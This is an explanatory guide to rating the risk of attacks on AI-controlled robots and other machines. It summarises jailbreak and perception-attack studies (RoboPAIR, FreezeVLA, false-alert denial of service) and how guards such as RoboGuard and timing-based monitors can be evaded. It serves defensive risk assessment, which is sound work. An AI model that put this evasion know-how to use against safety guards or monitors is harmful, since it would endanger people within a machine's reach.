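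For more complicated machines, engineers usually calculate a larger, simpler shape that is certain to contain the reachable set. Murguia and colleagues did this for a simulated system with three sensors and measured the distance from that shape to the dangerous states. The distance was positive for four of the seven possible combinations of attacked sensors, so undetected attacks on those combinations could not push the system into a dangerous state. The other three combinations all included sensor 2, so protecting it would rule out danger from undetected attacks on the other two sensors. A negative distance doesn't prove that a dangerous state is reachable, because the larger shape may overlap the dangerous states when the reachable set does not.

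In some systems, the error an attack can cause has no useful limit. If nothing corrected the cart's error, it could grow by 1 centimeter at every step forever. Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* that an attacker can cause unlimited error in an unstable process without detection. The detector's location also matters. In their example of seven connected water tanks, the detector monitored tank 1, and an attack substantially changed the level in tank 6 without triggering it.

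Real detectors also produce false alarms, and *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) considers attacks that hide among them. For these attacks, a strict limit would include every possible state, so the paper uses a limit that holds only with a chosen probability.

An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed could use a single 10-centimeter push, which would set off the cart's alarm but could still crush the hand before anyone responded. The assessor has to rate that attack separately, taking into account how quickly the alarm stops the machine.

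These calculations need a reliable mathematical model of the machine, which is hard to obtain for a robot controlled by a VLA. *GUARDIAN* (2026) extends the method to learned perception. It calculates every state consistent with a falsified sensor reading and replaces an action that could be unsafe in any of them. It assumes that the attacker can change each sensor value by at most a known amount. A printed patch may change some pixels by much more, and a real knife on the table doesn't falsify the reading.

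Without a reliable model or detector, the assessor can still use the robot's physical limits. An arm that reaches 80 centimeters can't hit someone standing 2 meters away unless it throws something or its base moves. The assessor should assume that an attacker could cause any movement within the arm's reach that the motors and independent safety layers allow.

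## Deciding how far safeguards reduce the rating

A separate controller that limits a robot arm's speed can reduce an injury from a broken bone to a bruise, whatever the AI model outputs, so it lowers the severity of any attack on that model. A filter that catches nine out of ten dangerous plans lowers only the likelihood of harm, because the plan it misses is just as harmful as it would be without the filter. A scoring system with a single mitigation factor, such as AIVSS, can fail to distinguish these two effects.

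To earn either kind of credit, a safeguard has to keep working during the attack and act before the harm occurs. It should also have held up in tests against someone trying to defeat it.

| Safeguard | Could the same attack disable it? | Does it act in time? | What an adversarial test should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force and speed limits in separate hardware | Only if the attacker can reach that hardware or its settings | Yes, since the machine never exceeds them | Nothing the model outputs can raise the limit |
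| Protected zone | Not if it is a fence, but possibly if the robot's own camera watches the zone | Only if the machine stops before a person gets from the edge to the danger | The machine stops even when the camera model misses the person |
| Emergency stop | Yes, if the signal passes through the model's computer | Only if someone is close enough and quick enough | The button works while the hijacked software keeps sending commands |
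| Screening of plans | Often, since the screen may rely on the same instruction or map | Yes, if the robot waits for the result and the scene doesn't change afterward | Attackers who know how the screen works still fail |
| Human supervisor | Yes, if the supervisor sees only the machine's own displays | Rarely with a fast arm, often with a slowly filling tank | Supervisors catch planted faults during ordinary shifts |

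Separate hardware is the strongest of these safeguards, but attackers can target it too. In 2017, attackers broke into a petrochemical plant in the Middle East and installed malware called Triton on the controllers that shut the plant down in an emergency. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), they had reached the safety system through the plant's other networks, and Triton gave them complete remote control of it. Bugs in Triton then caused an anomaly that several controllers detected, and the plant shut down.

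No AI model was involved, but the case shows that a separate safety system is not independent if an attacker can reach it over a network. An assessor shouldn't count the shutdown as proof that the safeguard worked, since a more careful attacker might have avoided the bugs. The FBI recommends isolated networks, locked cabinets and one-way links for data that leave the safety system. A robot's speed limit should have similar protection. It should get full credit if changing it requires a physical key, and none if the AI model can rewrite it, as with the settings file in Sun and Zhang's tests.

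### Stopping an arm in a third of a second

Suppose the tip of a robot arm is moving at 1.5 meters per second toward a person 0.5 meters away. The arm will hit the person in 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 0.33 seconds. A monitor that takes 0.1 seconds to detect the danger and 0.2 seconds to stop the arm would prevent the collision with about 0.03 seconds to spare. A supervisor who needs 1 second would be too late unless the danger was obvious while the arm was still at least 1.5 meters away.

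This calculation gives a gap of 5 centimeters, assuming that the arm keeps its full speed until it stops. If the arm slows evenly over the last 0.2 seconds, it stops 20 centimeters short. Either way, the monitor fails if the person is walking toward the arm at 1 meter per second, because contact comes after about 0.2 seconds, while the arm is still moving.

An attacker who can choose when the dangerous movement begins can also make the arm hit someone despite the monitor. If the person is 25 centimeters away when it begins, the arm travels 15 centimeters before it starts to brake and hits them 10 centimeters later, at about 0.87 meters per second. Braking cuts the impact energy to a third of what it would be at full speed. But if the attacker waits until the gap is 15 centimeters or less, the arm hits at its full 1.5 meters per second. The monitor therefore makes a serious injury less likely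 but doesn't rule it out.

A hardware limit of 0.25 meters per second does more, because it cuts the impact energy to 1/36 however close the person is. The arm also takes 2 seconds to cross half a meter, so even the supervisor has time to stop it. A slow arm can still crush a hand against a wall, so the robot also needs a force limit.

### Accidental faults and deliberate attacks

Engineers have well-established methods for judging safeguards against accidental faults. Under ISO 26262, the main standard for cars, they rate each hazard by its severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3). These ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D, that determines how much safety work the manufacturer must do. Hazards that need only ordinary quality management are rated QM, which is below A.

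Suppose a fault delays a car's brakes by half a second. This could kill someone (S3), but only in situations that make up less than 1% of driving time (E2), and most drivers could still avoid the accident (C2). The standard's table gives this hazard level A, the lowest of the four. An attacker who can trigger the delay just as a pedestrian steps into the road does not rely on chance for the timing, and the driver has little chance to react. With E4 and C3, the same delay would be at level D, the highest, although its severity is still S3.

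Exposure still matters when an attacker can't see the scene. If someone is within a robot's reach 1% of the time, a single command sent blindly has a 1% chance of arriving while a person is there. But if the attacker can send 100 such commands at unrelated times, the chance that at least one arrives while someone is within reach rises to 63%. An assessor should therefore use the ordinary exposure figure only if the attacker can neither watch the scene nor keep trying.

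Controllability needs a similar adjustment, because an attacker may hide the danger from the person meant to respond. *Safety Graph* (2026) assumes an attacker who can't change a plant's safety procedures but can falsify the sensor readings and operator displays those procedures depend on. It also considers attackers who exploit the side effects of a safety response.

Redundancy can also give less protection against attacks than against random failures. If two sensors each fail independently once in 1,000 trips, both will fail on only one trip in a million. But if they run the same software, one attack may disable both. In *Open Problems when Mapping Automotive Security Levels to System Requirements*, Rosenstatter and Olovsson warn that an attacker could exploit the redundancy itself by sending false messages while two backup modules each treat the other as the one in charge.

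For attacks, carmakers use ISO/SAE 21434, the standard that Nassi and colleagues adapted. The standard takes its safety ratings from ISO 26262 but replaces exposure and controllability with attack feasibility (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023, *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*).

| | ISO 26262 | ISO/SAE 21434 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of harm | Malfunction | Deliberate attack |
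| Harm covered | Injury to people | Safety, financial, operational and privacy harm |
| What is combined with severity | Exposure and controllability | The time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment an attack needs |
| Result | QM, or A to D | Risk from 1 to 5 |

If there are several ways to carry out an attack, the easiest one sets the feasibility rating. A strong safeguard against one method therefore doesn't lower the rating while an easier method remains available. The standard also leaves many details to its users, including what the different ratings mean. Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe an older method, EVITA, that keeps controllability as a separate factor when an attack could injure someone. This is useful for machines with a human operator, provided the assessor considers what the operator could do during the attack rather than during an ordinary fault.

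The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same weakness. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) applied both to the vision models of automated cars. One weakness is that such a model may report something impossible, like a pedestrian floating in the air. They judged its safety impact relatively low, partly because a driver might regain control, but considered the security risk higher because an attacker could cause the error on purpose. They gave misleading inputs made by an attacker the worst controllability rating, C3, because a highly automated car has no driver to fall back on.

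### When stopping causes the harm

Many safeguards respond to trouble by stopping the machine, but some attacks also stop it. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed that one altered camera image could make a vision-language-action model stop moving and keep it frozen whatever the user told it to do. The attack succeeded 76.2% of the time on average across three models: 95.4% for OpenVLA, 73.3% for SpatialVLA and 59.8% for π0.

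The attacker needed the model's parameters and direct control of the image it received, and the researchers tested the attack only on simulation benchmarks. These limits make the attack less likely in practice but don't make its effects harmless. A frozen robot can look as if it is on standby or has finished its task, so a monitor that checks for dangerous movements may miss it. The researchers suggest that freezing could interrupt surgery or cause a collision when a vehicle suddenly stops, though they tested neither.

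The safe state for a surgical robot depends on what it is doing. A robot holding a camera can usually stay still until someone replaces it. If it stops while suctioning blood, the surgeon may lose sight of the wound, and if it lets go of a clamped artery, the patient may bleed to death. Because cutting the power is not always safe, an assessor should give credit for an emergency stop only after checking what happens to the patient next, including how quickly the surgical team can take over.

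A car stopped on a highway can cause a crash even if its own passengers are unhurt at first. A driver approaching at 67 mph (30 meters per second) who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 meters per second squared needs 120 meters to stop. If a bend hides the stopped car until the driver is 80 meters away, the driver will hit it at about 49 mph. Pulling onto the shoulder would usually be safer than stopping in the lane.

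Pulling over can be dangerous too, as an accident in San Francisco on October 2, 2023 showed. A car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which also hit her. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the taxi stopped but misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision. It then started pulling over to the curb, as programmed, and dragged her about 20 feet at 7.7 mph. She was injured but survived.

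The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian 20 feet had not been attacked. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering consultancy Exponent identified three errors: the taxi failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and was wrong about its own location. Each error might have been harmless alone, but together they led the taxi to carry out a safety maneuver when it should have stayed where it was. At 7.7 mph, the car would cover 20 feet in about two seconds, so a remote supervisor would have had little time to understand what was happening.

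An attacker who could cause similar errors might make a safety response cause the injury, without disabling it. The assessor therefore has to consider each safe state together with the information the machine uses to choose it. For the taxi, a pressure sensor under the car might have detected the woman even though most of her was outside the lidar's view.

Attackers can also stop a machine with false alarms. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) tested whether false safety alerts could stop a simulated household robot, using four models and seven sets of safety instructions. In the worst conditions, the alerts stopped the robot 98.3% of the time. Every set of instructions that made the false alerts less effective also made the model less responsive to real hazards. The study covered only the models' decisions, not physical robots, but its results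 are still a good reason to give people a stop button that bypasses the model and to check who else could trigger a stop through the model.

### RoboGuard and later defenses

A screening program can prevent some harm by rejecting a plan before the robot moves. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called RoboGuard. It uses a second language model that does not read the user's prompt, which makes it harder for a jailbreak to affect both models.

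1. Before the robot goes into use, its designer writes general rules, such as "do not physically harm anyone," and describes what the robot can do.
2. During use, the second model applies these rules to the robot's current map. If the map shows a person and a doorway, for example, it may decide that the robot must never drive to the person and must not remain in the doorway. It writes these requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for what must happen always, never or eventually.
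3. A conventional program checks the proposed plan against the requirements. If the plan violates any of them, the program replaces it with one that follows them.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on the seven kinds of harm from the earlier tests of RoboPAIR, the automated jailbreak. In simulation, RoboPAIR got an unprotected robot to accept unsafe plans 92.3% of the time. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%, and the robot still completed all of its safe tasks. The rate was 2.5% when the attack could adapt to RoboGuard, and 5.2% when the attacker could also see RoboGuard's internal workings.

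On a physical robot, the same jailbreak succeeded in all 35 trials without RoboGuard and in none with it. Even if the 35 trials were independent, zero successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as about 8%.

RoboGuard also depends on the robot's map. In one test, the researchers told the robot to find a person and collide with them. At first there was no person on the map, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot detected someone, RoboGuard added a rule and blocked the collision. If an attack had hidden that person from the camera, RoboGuard would not have added the rule. The researchers acknowledge that a badly compromised map would make RoboGuard less effective, so their results don't justify lowering the rating for attacks on the robot's perception.

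A later study, *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested six screening systems against five kinds of jailbreak in a household simulator. With GPT-4o planning the robot's actions, the hazard occurred in 47.7% of unsafe trials without a guard and 23.9% with RoboGuard. RoboGuard may have done worse than in its designers' tests because the household tasks covered a wider range of dangers, such as fire and poisoning.

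RoboSafe, a newer system that checks each action just before the robot performs it, cut the hazard rate to 5.8%. But it blocked 91% of safe instructions, and the robot completed only 11.3% of its safe tasks, down from 64.8% without a guard. An owner would probably switch such a guard off, and an assessor can't lower the rating for a safeguard that nobody uses. RoboSafe also relied on the simulator's record of each object's position and state, which a real robot would have to work out from its sensors.

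At the other extreme, AgentSpec, which uses fixed rules, barely affected safe tasks but still let the hazard occur in 35.6% of unsafe trials. Showing a guard the robot's camera view made both systems that the researchers tested this way worse at stopping attacks. The researchers suggest that ordinary household objects in the image drew the guards' attention away from the dangerous instruction.

The guards also differed in speed. On safe tasks, AgentSpec added almost no time, while RoboGuard took an average of 7.6 seconds per task and RoboSafe 22.8 seconds. Such delays are acceptable if the robot waits for approval before it moves, but far too long if the guard has to respond to someone stepping in front of a moving arm.

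Other recent defenses restrict the robot's movement. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes one, VLSA, that uses control barrier functions to keep a VLA from colliding with objects. A control barrier function limits the robot's speed according to how much room it has left. Suppose an arm may approach a person no faster than 2*h* meters per second, where *h* is the distance between them, in meters, minus a 20-centimeter safety margin. At 50 centimeters the limit is 0.6 meters per second, at 30 centimeters it is 0.2, and at 20 centimeters the arm must stop approaching.

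*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a related method that keeps a safe backup path ready and switches to it if the planned movement would break a safety limit. Because these methods restrict movement whatever the model outputs, they can lower the severity rating as well as the likelihood. They justify these reductions only if the attacker can't fool the sensor that measures distance or reach the computer that runs the filter.

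Screening a robot's plans justifies a smaller reduction in the rating. In its designers' simulation, RoboGuard made unsafe plans about 40 times less common, but in the later household comparison it only halved the rate of hazards. The second result is the better guide for a household robot facing jailbreaks, so an assessor might halve the estimated likelihood of harm. Even that may be too large a reduction, because the attacks in the comparison targeted the robot's planner and were not designed to get around the guard.

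## Rating the injury or damage and how many it reaches

If a hijacked robot breaks a worker's forearm and the bone heals within two months, ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine safety controls, would normally place the injury in the lower of its two severity classes. IEC 62061, which covers much the same equipment, places a broken limb in the second highest of four. A rating of "class 3" or "S2" therefore means little unless the report also names the scale.

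### Five severity scales

The table paraphrases the classes in five widely used standards, from mildest to worst.

| Standard | Current edition | Classes for injury and death | Equipment and environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13849-1 (machine controls) | 2023 | S1: normally heals. S2: normally permanent, or death | No class |
| IEC 62061 (machine controls) | 2021, amended 2024 | 1: first aid. 2: needs a doctor. 3: broken limb or lost finger. 4: death, or loss of an eye or arm | No class |
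| ISO 26262 (road vehicles) | 2018 | S0: no injury. S1: light or moderate. S2: severe, survival probable. S3: survival uncertain, or death | S0 if nobody is hurt |
| IEC 61508 (electronic safety systems in general) | 2010 | A: minor injury. B: serious permanent injury, or one death. C: several deaths. D: very many deaths | Needs a separate scale |
| MIL-STD-882E (US military systems) | 2012, changed 2023 | Negligible: no lost workday. Marginal: at least one lost workday. Critical: permanent partial disability, or at least three people in the hospital. Catastrophic: death or permanent total disability | Included in every class |

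ISO 13849-1 sorts injuries into two classes by whether they normally heal. Bruises and uncomplicated cuts belong in S1, while amputation and death belong in S2. IEC 62061 has two lower classes for injuries that heal, separated by the treatment needed, and two upper classes for permanent injuries. It counts broken limbs as permanent, although many heal well.

The severity classes in ISO 26262 depend mainly on the threat to life. They draw on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which crash researchers use to grade injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (usually fatal). A crash rates S3 if it has more than a 10% chance of causing an injury of grade 5 or 6, and S2 if it has more than a 10% chance of causing one of grade 3 or above. Losing a finger is permanent but rarely life-threatening, so it could rate only S1.

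IEC 61508 is the only one of the five that places a single death below the top class. Its second-highest class is for accidents that kill several people, and its highest is for those that kill very many. The standard offers these classes as an example for users to adapt.

The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* covers the widest range of harm. According to a copy of its severity table from NDIA, a US defense industry association, a hazard is catastrophic if it could cause a death, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of more than $10 million. A $12 million warehouse fire that hurts nobody is catastrophic on this scale, but it is rated S0 under ISO 26262 and falls outside the classes of ISO 13849-1. *MIL-STD-882E* defines a mishap as unintentional, so a deliberate attack doesn't strictly qualify, but an assessor can still use the categories because the damage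 is the same.

The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Attachment A EU Injury Severity Rating Table* reproduces a scale that, unlike those above, was designed for household products. It has four levels, based on the medical treatment an injury needs and how it affects the victim's later functioning. A level 1 injury needs only first aid. A level 2 injury may need an emergency room visit but not usually a hospital stay, and the victim more or less recovers within about six months. A simple wrist fracture would usually be level 2. Level 3 normally means a hospital stay, with effects that last longer or never go away, and level 4 includes death and severe disability.

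Assessors should check which edition they are using, because some of these standards will soon change. The current ISO 13849-1 was published in April 2023 (ISO, 2023). IEC has amended IEC 62061 once (IEC, 2024), and voting on a second amendment was due to close in January 2026. ISO has marked the part of ISO 26262 that contains the severity classes for revision (ISO, 2018), but in March 2026 it was still drafting the vocabulary for the next edition. The 61508 Association expects a new IEC 61508 in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The latest version of the military standard is the US Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023).

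It's safest to describe the injury in words before choosing a class, because a reader who uses a different scale can still understand "broken forearm, full recovery expected."

### From movement to injury

A moving object's kinetic energy is *mv*²/2, where *m* is its mass and *v* is its speed. A 35 kg robot moving at 2 meters per second has 35 × 2² ÷ 2 = 70 joules. A 2,000 kg car moving at 13.4 meters per second (30 mph) has about 180,000 joules, roughly 2,600 times as much. The robot might bruise an adult or break a bone, while the car could easily kill them.

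A two-legged robot can also hurt someone by falling. If a 35 kg robot topples and its center of mass drops 60 centimeters, it releases 35 × 9.8 × 0.6 = 206 joules, almost three times its kinetic energy when moving at 2 meters per second. An attack that only cuts power to the motors could therefore seriously injure a small child standing next to the robot.

Energy is a poor guide to injury when the object is sharp. A robot that pushes a knife 5 centimeters with a force of 20 newtons, about the weight of two liters of water, does only 1 joule of work, but it can still cause a deep cut because the force acts on a tiny area. The same force produces a pressure of 4 newtons per square centimeter when spread over a 5-square-centimeter pad, and 10,000 newtons per square centimeter on a stretch of blade 2 centimeters long and a hundredth of a millimeter wide.

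Standards for robots that work near people limit both force and pressure. ISO published the limits in 2016 in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, which it incorporated into Part 2 of ISO 10218 in 2025. Part 2 covers the complete robot application, including the gripper and whatever it holds, so an arm that is acceptable with a padded gripper might be unacceptable with a knife.

The 2016 specification limits the force to 140 newtons when a robot clamps someone's hand or presses on their chest. For a brief bump that leaves the person free to move away, the limit is 280 newtons. It also provides a way to estimate the force of a bump by treating the body as a spring. The collision energy that compresses the spring is *μv*²/2, where *μ* combines the two masses: *μ* = *m*₁*m*₂ ÷ (*m*₁ + *m*₂). A spring of stiffness *k* under a force *F* stores *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two equal gives:

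*F* = *v*√(*μk*)

For the chest, the specification uses a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per meter. If the 35 kg robot moves as a single rigid block, *μ* is 18.7 kg, and a bump at 2 meters per second produces a peak force of about 1,370 newtons, nearly five times the limit. The robot would have to slow to about 0.41 meters per second to meet the limit. If the person has their back to a wall and can't move away, *μ* rises to the robot's full 35 kg, and the peak force at 2 meters per second rises to about 1,870 newtons.

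The pressure limits come from a study of when 100 healthy adults began to feel pain, so exceeding them doesn't show how severe an injury would be. It could range from brief discomfort to a crushed hand. The limits are also a poor guide to the risk to children or frail people. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, so an arm that stays within the limits in a factory isn't necessarily safe on a household robot.

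To choose a severity class, an assessor needs to know which part of the body the machine could hit, with what surface, and who is likely to be there. A blow that bruises an adult's thigh could fracture a toddler's skull. The rating should be based on the most vulnerable person who could credibly be within reach, given any barriers such as a locked factory door.

### Harm the injury scales leave out

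An attacker can do serious harm through a machine without it touching anyone. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes a flaw in Shark robot vacuums that let a researcher use one vacuum to control another and, on some models, see its live camera and a stored map of the home. People who learned that a stranger had been watching them might be afraid to stay in their own home. None of the five standards has a severity class specifically for that fear.

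The EU scale is easier to adapt because its levels depend on treatment and functioning. Someone who recovers after a few weeks of counseling could be rated level 2. Someone who still can't live alone or return to work after eight months could be rated level 3. The assessor should record this as an adaptation and look for medical evidence, rather than assume that every privacy breach causes an illness.

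Loss of an essential service needs a different calculation, because the severity depends on how long people can manage without the service and how quickly someone can restore it. Suppose an attack stops the pumps that supply water to 40,000 people, and the storage tanks hold enough for 12 hours. A three-hour outage affects nobody, but a 24-hour outage leaves all 40,000 without water for 12 hours. A patient on a ventilator may survive only minutes without it. None of the scales has a class for a lost service, so the assessor has to work out what illness, death or damage the outage would cause.

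A machine can endanger people long after it has stopped moving. One goal in Robey and colleagues' robot tests was to block an emergency exit. A robot dog sitting in a doorway has no kinetic energy, but it could trap people in a fire. The severity rating should reflect what would happen if a fire broke out while the robot was there, and the chance of a fire belongs in the likelihood rating.

That chance depends heavily on how long the robot stays. If a building has one serious fire a century, the chance of a fire during a particular eight-hour period is about one in 110,000. If a guard moves the robot after five minutes, the chance falls to about one in 10 million. These odds don't apply if an attacker blocks the exit and then sets a fire.

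A robot could also leave a cloth on a cold burner in the evening, and the cloth could catch fire when someone turns on the stove the next morning. A test that ends when the arm stops would record no harm, so the assessor should follow the situation until someone would normally notice the cloth and remove it. A smoke alarm may give people time to escape, but the kitchen could still burn.

### Counting machines and people

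A severity class usually describes one harmful event. Reach is a separate figure that covers how many machines an attacker could affect through one flaw and how many people each machine could harm. If a rater combines the two too early, a million robot vacuums that each scuff a table leg and one industrial robot that kills a worker might both be rated "critical", even though they call for very different responses.

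In the Shark case, Modern Robotics reports that the researcher saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one cloud region over 24 hours. About 674,000 gave a response linked to the feature that accepted commands. The researcher took control of only one other vacuum, which he owned, so 674,000 is an estimate of how many machines an attacker could have reached, not how many were hacked. Shark fixed the flaw from its own servers in July 2026, so owners didn't have to update anything.

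To estimate how many people an attack puts at risk, the assessor should count the people the hijacked machines could reach rather than the machines, counting each person only once. Ten hijacked robots in a room with two workers can injure at most two people, while one hijacked bus can injure dozens.

When one command can trigger many machines, the failures are linked, and the assessor should rate them together as one event, which can change the severity class. Suppose three robots each put a worker in the hospital, and all three workers recover fully. As separate accidents, each would be marginal under MIL-STD-882E. If one attack caused all three injuries, the event would be critical, because at least three people needed hospital treatment. Under IEC 61508, if 20 robots each killed one person in separate failures, the deaths would count as 20 class B events. If the robots failed together,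 the deaths would count as one event in class C or D.

Simultaneous failures can also overwhelm whatever usually limits the harm. Suppose a hospital has 30 delivery robots, each out of service 2% of the time, and enough spare staff to replace three. If the robots break down independently, more than three will be out of service only about 0.3% of the time. An attack on their shared software could stop all 30 at once, leaving the work of 27 robots undone. Multiplying the harm from one ordinary breakdown by 30 would badly understate the harm from the attack, because an ordinary breakdown harms almost nobody.

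### Unitree's shared flaws

The Chinese manufacturer Unitree makes the Go2 robot dog that Robey and colleagues tested, as well as larger robots. Recent security flaws in its products show why an assessor should consider injury, reach and the published score separately. All of these flaws involve ordinary software compromise rather than attacks on an AI model.

MITRE's *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), an entry in the public catalog of software flaws, describes an undocumented channel in the older Go1 robot dog that gives the manufacturer, and anyone else with the right key, complete remote control. MITRE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), published six months later, describes a flaw in firmware shared by the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. An attacker within Bluetooth range could take over the robot's computer. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025)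 quotes the researchers' warning that one infected robot could find and infect others nearby.

More flaws followed in 2026. NIST's *CVE-2026-27509* describes one that lets an attacker on the same network plant a program in a Go2 robot. The program runs when someone presses a button on the controller. A related flaw, described in vuln.today's *CVE-2026-27510*, can spread through programs that owners share in an app, so the attacker doesn't need to be near the robot. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22179* (2026) gives the related flaw's severity score.

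In August, the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two ways to take over the G1 EDU, a version of Unitree's humanoid that the company lists separately from the standard G1. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) covers the attack that works from the same network, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) covers the one that starts over Bluetooth. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) reports another Go2 flaw, published in October, that attackers can exploit over a network with only limited involvement by the user.

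The scores below use CVSS, with the version in parentheses. Scores from different versions aren't strictly comparable.

| Flaw | Robots | Score | Where the attacker must be | Patch status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-2894 | Go1 | 6.6 (3.1) | Anywhere, with the key | No fix listed in the record |
| CVE-2025-35027 | Go2, B2, G1, H1 | 7.3 (3.1) | Within Bluetooth range | Unitree announced fixes in 2025, but no fixed version is confirmed |
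| CVE-2026-27509 | Go2 | 8.5 (4.0) | On the same network | No fix listed in the record |
| CVE-2026-27510 | Go2 | 9.6 (3.1) | Anywhere, if the owner imports and runs the program | No fixed version confirmed |
| CVE-2026-76639 | G1 EDU | 8.7 (4.0) | On the same network | Firmware 1.5.5.0 reportedly blocks it, but this is unverified |
| CVE-2026-76640 | G1 EDU | 7.7 (4.0) | Within Bluetooth range | Same as above |
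| CVE-2026-115995 | Go2 | 9.4 (4.0) | On a network that reaches the robot | No confirmed fix; automated advice suggests 1.1.11.5 |

It is often unclear whether a flaw has been patched. In September 2025, Unitree said it had completed most of its fixes and would release them soon, according to IEEE Spectrum, but Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-39519* listed no fixed version for the shared Bluetooth flaw. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not confirm a fixed version for the G1 EDU in August. Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on September 1, but Modern Robotics reports that Laflamme had not checked whether it works.

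The base scores in the table don't rank the flaws by reach. The Go1 channel works from any distance but scores only 6.6 because the attacker needs a key. The shared Bluetooth flaw scores higher, although the attacker has to be nearby. The base scores also leave out injury, which CVSS 4.0 covers in its optional Safety metric.

They can also miss an obvious physical effect. MITRE's record for the shared Bluetooth flaw lists no impact on availability, but the researchers rebooted the robot in their demonstration. The reboot could be the most dangerous part of the attack if it makes a humanoid fall over.

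An assessor has to look at the robot to estimate the injury. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, quotes Laflamme's warning that an attacker could disable the G1's collision detection. He puts the robot's weight at about 90 pounds (41 kg). At 2 meters per second, it would have about 82 joules of kinetic energy, and a fall could release more. Nobody has measured the injury such an attack would cause, but a fatal head injury to a small child is credible. That would put a G1 in a home with children in class 4 of IEC 62061. In a locked laboratory with trained adults, class 3 may be more reasonable if the worst credible injury is a broken leg.

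The evidence on reach is weaker. Laflamme spread the attack between only two robots in one room, and Unitree's July change to its cloud service blocks the exact method he used, according to The Hacker News. An assessor could estimate the reach of a working version from Bluetooth range. If 30 vulnerable robots share a warehouse, one infection might reach all 30. If another 100 are in separate homes too far apart to connect, an attacker would have to visit each one. The assessor should therefore record a possible linked event of 30 robots, not 130.

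A weakness in the updates themselves could reach further. NIST's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) reports that an attacker could alter firmware that Unitree robots would then trust, and that the flaw appeared to affect every model on sale in February 2026. No public method existed for getting the altered firmware onto a robot without its owner's knowledge, so an attack is much less likely than with a flaw that has a working demonstration.

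Fixing a flaw reduces its reach if owners install the update. If 600 of 1,000 robots have a fix that works, 400 remain vulnerable, and each can still cause the same injury. Robot fixes are often hard to confirm. Modern Robotics cites a new database in which only 127 of 255 robot-specific flaws (about 50%) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of flaws in AI software. Until someone verifies that an update works, the assessor should count robots with that update as still vulnerable.

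## Judging whether the harm can be undone

On September 21, 2026, workers at a food factory in Goseong, South Korea, stopped a palletizing robot to deal with a fault. They restarted it without noticing that one man was still inside, tidying products on a pallet, and it crushed his upper body. He died four days later, according to the news report *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* (설, 2026). This was an accident, not an attack, but it shows that whether harm can be undone depends on what someone is trying to restore.

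| What someone tries to restore | In the Goseong accident |
|---|---|
| The machine's service | The operators had already dealt with the fault, so they could probably have restarted the robot the same day. On the day the man died, the labor ministry ordered work at the site to stop |
| The damaged objects or environment | Workers can restack or replace the products on the pallet |
| The injured person's health | Surgeons operated on his fractured spine, but he died |
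| The financial loss | An insurer or a court can award his family money for lost income |

A company's announcement that operations have resumed means only that the machine is back in service. The optional Recovery metric in CVSS 4.0 also covers only the restoration of service. An assessor who writes "reversible" should therefore specify what can be restored.

The answer can also change within days. The man may have seemed likely to survive when the surgeons operated, but the company said he then developed sepsis and acute kidney failure. A judgment made in the first hours after an injury is a forecast, so the assessor should date it and check it later.

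The assessor should record whether compensation is available, but should count it as restoration only when the loss was financial. If an attack ruins $5,000 worth of flour, a payment of $5,000 puts the bakery back roughly where it was, but no payment restores a lost finger. Insurance also moves a loss from one party to another without removing it.

### Measuring what can be restored

An assessor can measure reversibility as the share of the loss that someone can restore within a stated time and at a stated cost. The assessor records the loss suffered in the meantime separately, because later restoration does not undo it.

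Suppose an attack cuts the power to 10,000 homes. Engineers reconnect 8,000 of them after three hours and the rest after six, at a cost of $20,000. The restored share is 80% at three hours and 100% at six. The loss suffered meanwhile is:

10,000 × 3 + 2,000 × 3 = 36,000 home-hours without power

Now suppose an attack destroys four identical pumps at a factory. Engineers can install the only spare within two days for $10,000. The other three replacements cost $50,000 each and take 180 days to arrive and install. The loss suffered meanwhile is:

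4 × 2 + 3 × 178 = 542 pump-days

| | Power cut | Destroyed pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Restored within six hours | 100% | 0% |
| Restored within a week | 100% | 25% |
| Restored within 180 days | 100% | 100% |
| Cost of full restoration | $20,000 | $160,000 |
| Loss suffered meanwhile | 36,000 home-hours | 542 pump-days |

If each missing pump costs the factory $1,000 a day, waiting for replacements costs $542,000, more than three times the price of the replacements. Yet with a limit of 180 days, both attacks look completely reversible.

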